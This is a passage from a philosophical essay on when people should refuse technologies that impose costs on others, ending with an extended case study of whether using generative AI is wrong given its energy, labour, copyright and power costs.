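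Williams tried to work out when the charge of moral self-indulgence is fair. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, he argues that acting on principle and producing a worse result isn't enough to make someone self-indulgent. A man who dies bravely in a foolish cause may be rash, but he isn't self-indulgent, partly because he loses his own life. The charge is fair when a person cares less about other people than about being someone who cares about them. Her attention has shifted from what they need to her own generosity, and she takes pleasure in that. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent in this way as easily as anyone else.

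The thought "not through me" doesn't prove self-indulgence either. According to Williams, it isn't a motive, so we have to ask what motive lies behind it. It may be fear of being tainted, pride, or a plain objection to what the person would have to do. Pugh's remark about her conscience could express any of these. But she spent years as an officer of a society that was trying to end slavery, which suggests that she cared more about the slaves than about keeping her own wardrobe untainted. An abstainer who knows the origin of everything in her kitchen but has never asked whether conditions on the farms have improved has more reason to worry that she is being self-indulgent.

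### Who pays for a refusal

Thoreau acknowledged that his neighbours feared what disobedience would do to their property and families, and he agreed that anyone who refused would have to live on very little. He found that he lost less by refusing than he would have by obeying, but that might not be true for someone with three children and a mortgage.

Refusing often burdens people who never agreed to it. George's children would bear some of the hardship caused by his principles. Williams notes that George's wife has some reason to care about her husband's integrity, whereas the villagers have no interest in the botanist's. A nurse who gives up her car may leave her patients short of care, and a man who cancels every visit to his elderly father overseas deprives his father too. This doesn't show that they are wrong to refuse, but they can't count the sacrifice as entirely their own.

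Opponents also demand consistency, like the critic who asked the sugar boycotters about their silver forks, but nobody can avoid every tainted product. Thoreau still has the best answer, which is that a man has "not every thing to do, but something", and being unable to do everything doesn't make it necessary to do something wrong. Thoreau paid his highway tax because he wanted to be a good neighbour, and he kept taking whatever advantages he could get from the state he was defying.

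So partial refusal isn't pointless, but it is still fair to ask why someone gives up one thing and not another. If she refuses avocados, which she dislikes, and keeps her phone, which she loves, her friends may suspect that she fits her principle to her tastes. She needs a way of deciding what to refuse that doesn't depend on what she would miss.

### The asteroid and the ray guns

Budolfson makes a careful case against burdensome refusals in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*. Budolfson imagines that a mining expedition has knocked an asteroid into a path towards the Earth. If everybody goes to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it in unison, they will destroy it. Hardly anyone is going, but each person who does will delay the end of the world by a thousandth of a second. Budolfson thinks that nobody has to spend one of their last weeks on a miserable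 trip to Kansas for that, and that the same goes for emissions cuts that demand a lot of the person making them.

His principle applies when most other people won't cooperate and the result will be bad whatever one person does. She then has no duty to cooperate alone if all of these are true:

- It would cost her a significant sacrifice.
- She has no other significant reason to do it, such as somebody's welfare or rights.
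- Most other people would not do it in her place.
- It would not make her part of a successful solution to some other shared problem.

This leaves her with a political duty, which Budolfson illustrates with a stampede. Everyone in it holds a button, and the stampede will stop peacefully once more than half of them press. Each person must press, but nobody has to stop running alone and be trampled to death. Similarly, people must support good climate policy, but they needn't make large sacrifices while others carry on. Budolfson says that refusing to cooperate when almost nobody else does is only refusing to be a sucker, whereas refusing when almost everyone else cooperates is free-riding, which is often wrong.

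One reply uses Glover's principle. A thousandth of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to about 93 days, so a week in Kansas would give the world a total of three months of life. Budolfson answers with a case about torture. Ten thousand men are about to suffer an hour of pain, each on a dial set to 9,999. We must either turn every dial up by one notch, which none of them will feel, or inflict 9,999 notches on another man who would otherwise feel nothing. Simple addition favours torturing the extra man, because that adds 9,999 notches rather than 10,000, but almost everyone would turn up the dials instead.

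This is a strong objection to adding up harms that nobody can feel, but a weaker one to the estimates of climate deaths, because a death is a perceptible harm. Anyone who accepts those estimates will say that a driver has a significant reason to cut her emissions, and so Budolfson's second condition fails. He would reply that the risk she adds is no greater than the risks people take when they boil water for tea. Most of the dispute is therefore about how large the expected harm is, and the principle can't settle it.

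Skjerve and Lavik doubt that climate change is like the asteroid. The asteroid is certain to hit, but voters in rich countries may still choose governments that act on climate change. They are also not sure that certainty would remove every duty. In one example, Chuck, who has a severe nut allergy, collapses on a plane. Bob reasonably believes that the damage is done, so he goes on eating his peanuts while a doctor tries to save Chuck, and most people would think badly of Bob for this.

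Budolfson offers a case that supports the opposite conclusion. Hundreds of people leaving a stadium walk in front of an ambulance, and one more person, who can't persuade them to wait, crosses too. He thinks she does nothing wrong. The two verdicts are compatible if we consider how much each person would give up by holding back. Bob could put his peanuts away with almost no trouble, so even a slight reason to do so is enough, while the woman at the stadium would have to wait for the whole crowd to go home.

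Budolfson says his argument doesn't excuse wasteful emissions, which people can avoid without significant sacrifice. He also accepts that symbolic value can give someone a reason to refuse, but he thinks it usually makes refusing admirable rather than required. He suggests refusing may become a duty where serious violations of people's rights are essential to the act. Hill's examples concern groups that are corrupt beyond repair, and Budolfson sees no clear likeness between them and everyday driving, which would be unobjectionable under a proper carbon tax. On this view, Hill's argument could apply to Bob's cart but not to buying a tank of petrol.

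There is also a practical reason to be wary of the futility argument. Glover worried that if people accepted that an act is harmless when it makes no difference, they would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, describes his odd solution, which was to let only a few specialists know the idea. That would be hard to arrange, and a user can guard against the danger more simply by asking whether she would accept the same excuse from a company.

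### Six questions, in order

These arguments suggest an order in which to think about a particular use of a technology.

1. **Does it commit a grave wrong or pay directly for one?** If so, refuse, unless refusing would lead to something about as bad, as it would for the botanist. Careful use is no answer here, because buying half as many dresses from Bob still pays him to keep slaves. This question comes first because the size of one person's effect doesn't settle it.
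2. **How much harm should we expect from this use?** A rough figure is enough, and "too small to notice" doesn't mean none.
3. **What good does it do, and what else would do nearly as well?** This has to be weighed against the expected harm, and the two together decide most ordinary cases.
4. **Can the user reduce the harm or repair it?** If she can really do so, careful use becomes much more attractive. A payment that goes to somebody else, as most offsets do, counts for less.
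5. **Is the refusal organised and visible?** A boycott that many people have joined, with a demand that someone could meet, adds a reason that a private decision lacks. It also brings in fairness, since a person who carries on buying may now be free-riding.
6. **What would refusing do to her power to press for change?** Giving something up may make her more credible as a campaigner, or it may take her out of the room where people make the decisions.

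The last two questions usually matter only when the earlier ones leave the decision nearly balanced. An exception is a large boycott that is close to succeeding, which can be a good reason to give up something fairly harmless.

### A weekend in Montreal and a night shift

Suppose a woman in London sees a cheap fare and thinks of flying to Montreal for a weekend's shopping. She knows nobody there and would enjoy taking the train to Edinburgh for the weekend almost as much.

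The flight does harm mainly through its exhaust, not by directly funding a grave wrong. On Bressler's estimate, her seat's share of the exhaust has about a 1 in 2,100 chance of causing a death. She gains only the difference between two pleasant weekends, which seems too little to justify that risk even if the estimate is several times too high. Budolfson's principle doesn't justify the flight either, because she would give up nothing significant by staying in Britain.

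She should refuse the flight. She might offer to make up for it by giving £1,000 to a malaria charity, but she can give the money and still take the train. Nobody is organising a boycott of Montreal, and going to Edinburgh wouldn't reduce her influence over climate policy.

The nurse drives 22 miles each way to her night shift because no bus runs. If she works 150 shifts a year, her car emits about 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which by the same estimate is a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing a death. A year of her commuting therefore does more harm than the weekend in Montreal, but it also does more good, because it lets her look after sick people on 150 nights, and she has no other way to get there.

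If the nurse resigned, her patients might go without care. More probably, the hospital would hire another nurse who also drove to work, so her resignation would do little or nothing to reduce driving. Nobody would see it as a protest. She would also lose her standing as an employee, which she needs to persuade the hospital to run a minibus.

So she should drive, but she should also do what she reasonably can to reduce the harm, by sharing the car with a colleague on the same shift or choosing a more efficient one when she next has to replace it. If the night staff ask for the minibus together, they may cut more emissions than any one of them could by giving up a car. If they get it, she will no longer have her best reason for driving.

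Both verdicts apply to particular uses, not to the technology as a whole. The woman in London may still fly to see a dying parent, and the nurse's verdict doesn't justify driving to the corner shop. Giving up a technology altogether makes most sense in three situations. First, the wrong may lie in how the product is made, so that every purchase funds it, however good the use. Second, nearly all of a person's uses may fail the comparison, as flying might for someone whose family lives nearby and whose work never takes her abroad. Third, a person may know that she judges her own cases badly. Someone who finds a special reason for every flight may do better with a rule against flying except in emergencies than by deciding each time.

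### Where people would still disagree

Almost any moral theory permits the nurse to drive, but people disagree more about the flight. A strict consequentialist might change their verdict if the traveller would be miserable in Edinburgh. Sinnott-Armstrong would see nothing wrong with the flight, though he would want the traveller to campaign for laws against wasteful emissions.

The deeper disagreement is about the first question. Utilitarians don't treat it as separate, because they count a grave wrong against an act only to the extent that the act adds to the harm. On their view, George should take the job, and Carla may buy the slave-made dress if her money changes nothing. Thoreau would refuse in both cases. So would a Catholic who thought that working in the laboratory meant sharing its aim. Williams would let George refuse without laying down a rule for other chemists.

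Zheng would object to the order of these questions. She argues that separating oneself from an injustice matters when we judge individuals but does little to change society, and that it can shift attention from the system to a contest between good and bad people. Someone who agreed would ask the last two questions first, and consider what the campaign needs before what they may buy.

These differences affect what a climate campaigner should do if a government on another continent invites her to speak. A consequentialist would tell her to go if the speech is likely to prevent more emissions than the flight causes, and Zheng's approach also favours going if the movement needs her there. But if she gave up flying twenty years ago and has built her life and public work around that decision, Williams's argument gives her a reason to speak by video instead, even if slightly fewer people would listen.

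## Is it wrong to use generative AI because of its costs to others?

Generative AI means programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures or computer code on request. It is a good test of the earlier arguments because it has several kinds of external cost. It uses a lot of electricity, depends partly on badly paid work in poor countries, and may move income and power from workers to the companies that own the largest systems. Those companies have also trained these systems on other people's writing and pictures, often without asking.

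### What AI costs other people

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. In November, the IEA still expected this use to double, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI accounts for only part of the total, but that part is growing fastest. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) says that AI uses a few percent of America's electricity, less than lighting does. He cites an IEA estimate that all data centres together cause less than 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

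The harm near a particular data centre can be much worse than these shares suggest. Ostrovsky describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put up gas turbines to power a data centre in Memphis. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Many other data centres draw power from the grid or stand far from any town.

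Data centres may also raise their neighbours' electricity bills. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame bad forecasts instead. Pigou would have said that the power companies gained what their customers lost, but a pensioner with electric heating is still worse off.

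Laurent (2026), in *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?*, cites Google's estimate that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot in May 2025 used 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. The software developer Simon Willison gives Google's total water use in 2025 as 10.9 billion gallons (41 billion litres), and calculates that this would water about 40 of the 120 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley. The harm depends on whether the water comes from a place that is short of it, which neither number shows.

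Karl de Fine Licht (2025), in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, cites wages as low as $1.50 an hour for people in Kenya and Nigeria who had to deal with offensive and traumatic material so that companies could refine their AI models. These wages fit Buddeberg's report of pay at or below subsistence level.

The harm from using people's work as training material is harder to measure. Eugen Rochko, who spent a decade building and leading the social network Mastodon, calls these works stolen in *Objections to "AI"*. He argues that people put their work online to be seen, to get feedback and to add to a common pool of knowledge, not to help build a machine that would replace them. He says that creators now share less openly and put up more paywalls, which harms everyone who used to read or look at their work for free.

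Power is difficult to measure too, but spending gives some idea of it. Few governments could match what five large technology companies invested in 2025. They invested more than $400 billion that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and investment was due to rise by another 75 percent in 2026.

### A short chat and a long task

The electricity one request uses depends mainly on what the user asks for. *TokWatt* (Abderaouf Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them to count roughly the same things. The table uses the paper's central figures. Its last column compares the carbon dioxide from each use with the 8.9 kilograms from the 22-mile drive, based on the average American mix of power stations, which emits 341 grams per kilowatt-hour.

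| Use | Electricity (watt-hours) | Range of estimates | Uses that emit as much as the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 77,000 |
| One picture | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 22,000 |
| An answer from a model that reasons at length first | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 5,600 |
| A short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 210 |
| One task for an agent | 150 | 60–290 | 170 |

These figures leave out the energy used to develop the models. Ostrovsky includes a share of it and estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. At that rate, about 43,000 messages would match the drive. Someone who worries about the climate and chats with a free chatbot a few times a day would do better to focus on other things she does.

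Agents are different because they are programs that work through a task on their own, calling a model many times. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured his own use in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks in 2026, he typed 1,138 requests into Claude Code, a programming agent, and these requests set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96 percent of the text the model processed was material it had already read at an earlier step. He estimates that this used about 170 kilowatt-hours, though the true figure could be between 70 and 330.

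At that rate, a year of Hausfather's agent use emits about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving 900 miles in an average American petrol car. By Bressler's estimate, emitting that much has a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing a death. It is about half of what a return flight from San Francisco to New York emits. Hausfather makes a similar trip twice a year to see his ageing parents, and says he doesn't worry much about it.

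Bahi's figure for an agent task comes from Hausfather, so it doesn't independently confirm Hausfather's estimate. Bahi calls the agent estimates the least certain in his collection because they rest on two people's records and on guesses about how much energy rereading takes. No AI company has published a measurement for agent tasks.

Even so, these doubts are too small to account for the gap in electricity use between chats and agents. That gap explains how AI can need enormous power stations even though a single chat request uses very little electricity. Bahi calculates that a billion chat messages a day need about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and gave ten tasks to agents every day, they would use about 63 gigawatts, roughly the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2026.

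### Costs that come before the first question

Much of the harm happens before anyone uses a model. Companies train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it until it predicts them well. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The Memphis turbines powered the data centre that trained it. Companies use many times more computing on experiments and on models they never release than on final training runs. They also copy books and pictures, and hire people to read traumatic material, before releasing a model.

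A person who asks a question today can't cause any of that, but she may contribute to the next model, just as Bob's customers may contribute to his next batch of dresses. AI companies keep building new models, and the power they need to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year.

The pollution from generating the answers in a short chat hardly matters. If using AI in this way is wrong, it must be because the user is helping to pay for the next model or taking part in something they ought to stay out of.

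### One university

De Fine Licht, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, considers both reasons in asking whether a university should ban or heavily restrict its students' use of generative AI. He reports that more than 27 percent of America's leading research universities already discourage it. He looks at one university at a time and sets aside whether the students themselves do wrong.

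He argues first that a ban at one university would make almost no difference to how companies train models or treat their data workers, because they build general models for everybody. He thinks the university's own effect on the climate is "effectively zero", even if we count expected harm as Broome does. Water may be an exception, because students' requests could add to the demand on a scarce supply. But a ban might not reduce use much. Students, especially those with less money or weaker schooling, would go on using the tools secretly, and they would be less likely to have versions that protect their privacy.

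"Effectively zero" is wrong for a large university, at least if Bressler's estimate is roughly right. Suppose 30,000 students each ask for twenty short answers and three longer, reasoned ones on 200 days a year. On Bahi's figures and the American grid, that emits about 43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a death. If each student also gives an agent one task a day, the total rises to about 350 tonnes and the chance to about 1 in 13, a risk no university would call zero if it came from a chemistry laboratory.

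De Fine Licht's conclusion still holds for ordinary chat, but for a different reason. The 43 tonnes come to 1.4 kilograms per student, about what a car emits in three and a half miles. A year's help with studying is probably worth more than that. The comparison is closer for agents, and a university might reasonably ask students to use them only for work that needs them.

De Fine Licht also suggests that generative AI could do the climate more good than harm, citing savings in areas such as mobile networks and buildings. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, collected prominent claims of this kind and found that most were about older types of AI, which use much less energy than chatbots. Some of de Fine Licht's examples are generative, such as a model that simulates a century of climate 25 times faster than the usual method. But a student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution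 doesn't contribute to that benefit. He also suggests that universities could buy carbon offsets, but this would work only if the credits were far better than average.

The other argument is that a university should not take part in exploitation or environmental damage, whether or not it makes a difference. De Fine Licht gives several replies:

- Exploitation isn't built into AI. Companies need few workers to train a model, so they could afford to treat them decently.
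- A tool that someone else builds on a freely available model is further removed from any wrong done in making that model.
- A university can meet its responsibility by pressing companies for better conditions while it goes on using their products.
- The argument proves too much. The minerals in computers and servers also come from damaging mines and exploited workers, so a university that followed it consistently would have to ban computers, and could then do very little teaching or research.

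The last reply refutes any rule that forbids every connection with a wrong. Budolfson made the same point about oil companies. The reply doesn't refute theories that treat involvement as a matter of degree, because these can treat computers and chatbots differently. A modern university can't work without computers, but universities taught perfectly well without chatbots until late 2022, so the need for chatbots is weaker and can justify less involvement. De Fine Licht would answer that students without AI will fall behind students elsewhere who have it, which is a real disadvantage and grows as employers come to expect AI skills.

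His first reply is weaker than it looks, because slavery isn't essential to making dresses either, and that doesn't excuse a customer who buys one from Bob. The reply is still useful for choosing what to campaign for. If fair pay for data workers would cost an AI company little, a large customer can reasonably insist on it.

His findings apply only partly to individuals. One student's use makes even less difference than a university's, but she can usually give up a chatbot far more easily than a university can give up computers, so the comparison with computers does less to excuse her. A university also has more power than she does, because it buys licences in bulk, as Milwaukee's council bought clothes, and trains the people whom AI companies want to hire. De Fine Licht thinks that universities acting together could change how these companies treat workers, and that they may therefore have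 a stricter duty to try than other customers, though he admits that many will fall short.

### A duty to deny the industry power

William Bowman, an academic at the University of British Columbia, starts with individuals in his March 2026 essay *Against Vibes Part 2*. He thinks something is ethically wrong with the present situation but finds most of the usual arguments poor. He first sets out his own principles: people must not cause avoidable harm, harms can't be measured against each other, and no amount of pleasure makes up for a harm.

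He then rejects four arguments against using generative models. Electricity from clean sources harms nobody, and one person's use doesn't lead anyone to build a data centre. Copying protected work may be illegal, but he doesn't see whom it harms, and he thinks copyright itself does a lot of damage. If a model produces rubbish, the person who passes it on is at fault. One user probably puts nobody out of work, since managers decide whom to sack.

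The argument Bowman accepts is about power, and it distinguishes the models from the industry that owns them. The industry builds data centres without caring who needs the water, forces AI into search engines and customer service, and lets owners of computers replace skilled workers. These harms wouldn't stop if one person gave up her chatbot. Bowman concludes that using a model isn't wrong in itself, but that everyone has a duty to deny the industry power. He isn't sure that any of his own efforts to do this work, but he teaches people what the models can't do, argues for restrictions at his university, refuses to pay, and sets up countermeasures against companies that collect data.

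Young would recognise this as a duty to change an unjust process, and Bowman's version has the advantage of naming an opponent. But his argument that people may keep using the models depends on the factual claim that paying for a subscription does nothing to support the industry, because investors and lenders keep it going. He writes that the industry would have as much power as it has now even if every human being boycotted it.

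The claim is partly right. The five companies in the IEA's figures earn much of their money from other things, such as advertising, online shopping and software. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot contributes $240 a year, about a three-billionth of the $700 billion that the IEA's forecast implies for 2026. Bowman also says that companies seem to lose money on most subscriptions.

But investors put in money because they expect customers to repay it. Ostrovsky reports that revenue at the fastest-growing leading AI company has risen roughly tenfold a year, while ChatGPT has gone from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Revenue growing that fast doesn't stay small beside investment for long, and it is the best evidence a company can show a lender. A worldwide boycott would leave the industry with its buildings and chips, but it is hard to imagine anyone financing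 more. Companies often sell at a loss to win customers, so loss-making subscriptions don't show that customers don't matter.

One subscription therefore adds very little support to the industry, probably of the same order as its price. It could add more if investors put in several dollars for each dollar of new revenue.

Bowman partly concedes this. In a note added after discussions with readers, he says that use may provide data that attract further investment, and he finds the point "pretty compelling". It weakens his position more than he acknowledges. He thinks that no benefit can outweigh an avoidable harm, however small, so on his view any avoidable use that strengthens the industry must be wrong. That would forbid almost all casual use, including his own unenthusiastic use of the models his university provides. Someone who thinks that small harms can be outweighed can more easily reply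 that a good enough use justifies a tiny contribution.

People who fear that AI companies are developing something dangerous object to the next model itself, so greener electricity or better pay for data workers would not reassure them. Paying for the current model should trouble them more than any other part of their use, because the money helps fund the next one. If they are right about the danger, withholding even one three-billionth of the funding could be worthwhile, because so many people would bear the risk.

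### People who refuse

Some people have given up generative AI or never started using it. Rochko's three ethical reasons match the costs above. They are the training material, the energy, and the transfer of power from most people to a few billionaires. On energy, he objects that these systems use far more computing than older methods for the same result, but that depends on the task. By Bahi's figures, a short chat answer uses about 150 times as much energy as an older program needs to sort a piece of text into categories, but only about as much as Google reported in 2009 for a web search.

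Many of Rochko's other reasons aren't about costs to others. He thinks that people who let a machine think for them lose the skill, that artists who replace their collaborators with software become isolated, and that culture becomes more uniform. The first two mainly concern the user's own good. They can make abstaining sensible even if the harm to strangers is negligible, but they don't show that a user wrongs anyone.

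The American campaign group Food & Water Watch has promised not to use generative AI in its content while it campaigns for a moratorium on AI data centres (DiFelice, 2026, *Food & Water Watch's Promise to You*). The evidence on campaigners supports this kind of refusal best. A group that wants to stop data centres would lose credibility if readers found that a chatbot had written its leaflets.

*The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two American workers who won exemptions from using AI in their jobs. David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, wrote to his employer in August 2026 asking for an exemption based on his Humanist beliefs. He said that AI interferes with people's ability to earn a living, damages the environment and steals human creativity, and that he could not "in good conscience, partake in the use and proliferation of this technology".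 The university agreed in September, after finding that the exemption placed no undue burden on his department. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, had won a similar exemption earlier that year as a Unitarian Universalist.

American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for sincere religious beliefs, and it can cover non-religious ones like Durman's. But both employers agreed, so there is no court ruling to serve as precedent. Nugent points out that another Humanist might think it wrong *not* to use AI where it helps people. He also doubts whether personal responsibility requires Durman to avoid AI, since Durman could read a program's output and then use his own judgement.

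Thomas Hill's conditions for a symbolic protest help explain what Durman has done. He condemns the technology and has shown this openly, at some risk to his standing at work. It is less clear whether he had a more effective way to oppose it, though publicity for the case may encourage others to ask.

Other people refuse to use only some kinds of generative AI. *Against Abstinence And Image Gen* (Anti-Entropics, 2026), written by an artist and software engineer, argues that no artist can use image generators in good faith, because the pictures have the look of far-right propaganda. The essay treats programs that write code separately, since code is usually only a tool for making something else, and the question there is about external costs. An artist can consistently hold both views if she objects to what image generators produce, but only to the costs of programs that write code.

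Hausfather thinks neither guilt nor abstinence is the right response. He sends simple jobs to smaller models, which use perhaps a seventh to a fifth as much energy for the same amount of text, and tries not to use agents frivolously. He expects cleaner electricity to help far more, since it could cut his own AI emissions by about 90 percent. He doesn't expect better chips to cut total emissions, because companies have so far responded to cheaper computing by doing more of it, as Jevons would have predicted. His remedies would reduce carbon emissions but do nothing for data workers or people whose work was used to train the models.

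### Can anyone boycott AI out of existence?

Some opponents want to turn private refusals into a movement. Tech Policy Press' *People have the right to refuse AI* urges readers to stop engaging with AI and to take their money out of it, noting that many people don't know their pensions are invested in it. Someone who uses a free chatbot may well be more connected to AI through her pension than through the chatbot, although if she sells her shares, someone else will own them. Writing About Our Generation's *On Refusing AI* mentions mutual aid groups called Stop GenAI, protests in San Francisco by Stop the AI Race, and groups of writers against AI.

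The programmer and ecologist Alice Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, tells people who hate AI that she is on their side. She accepts that AI relies on exploited labour, helps surveillance and threatens the work of billions of people. But she argues that nobody can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence. She says that refusing to use it is understandable and might help, but won't work, and that people who hate AI must aim higher and try to shape what happens.

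Cecile is surely right that a boycott won't make AI disappear, since anyone who has downloaded a freely available model can keep running it even if every subscriber leaves. But people rarely boycott a product to abolish it. Those who gave up sugar in 1791 wanted to end the slave trade. People could likewise boycott an AI company to demand fair pay for data workers, filters on gas turbines or a halt to a particular line of research. Cecile's argument doesn't count against such campaigns, which would be one way of shaping the technology.

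Heavy press coverage and good alternatives seem to have helped earlier boycotts. AI users can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, so a campaign against a single company, with a demand it could meet, is easy to join. A campaign against all of AI is much harder to join, and it gives no company a reason to behave better than its rivals. Most users also couldn't take part by cancelling a subscription, since more than 90 percent of Americans who use AI use free chatbots. They could contribute only by leaving or speaking up.

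How far a person can opt out of AI depends on what counts as using it. She can decline to open a chatbot, cancel a subscription and turn down a program that offers to write her emails. Bowman, who keeps his spending on AI to about $10, also suggests models that run on a person's own computer, though he found the ones he tried little better than toys. AI that other people have chosen to use is much harder to avoid. Companies put it into search results and telephone helplines, and Bowman says the authorities use it to decide whom to investigate. Durman's exemption covers only what he does himself, so he may still receive documents that a colleague wrote with a chatbot.

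Someone who calls her bank and reaches an AI system hasn't chosen to use AI in any sense that could make her complicit, just as Alice wasn't complicit when Bill stole her car. She does choose her other uses of AI, and that choice matters most when the use is heavy and the purpose is minor. Hausfather's example of heavy use is five agents running in parallel. Someone might use them for a hard research problem or to settle a bet.
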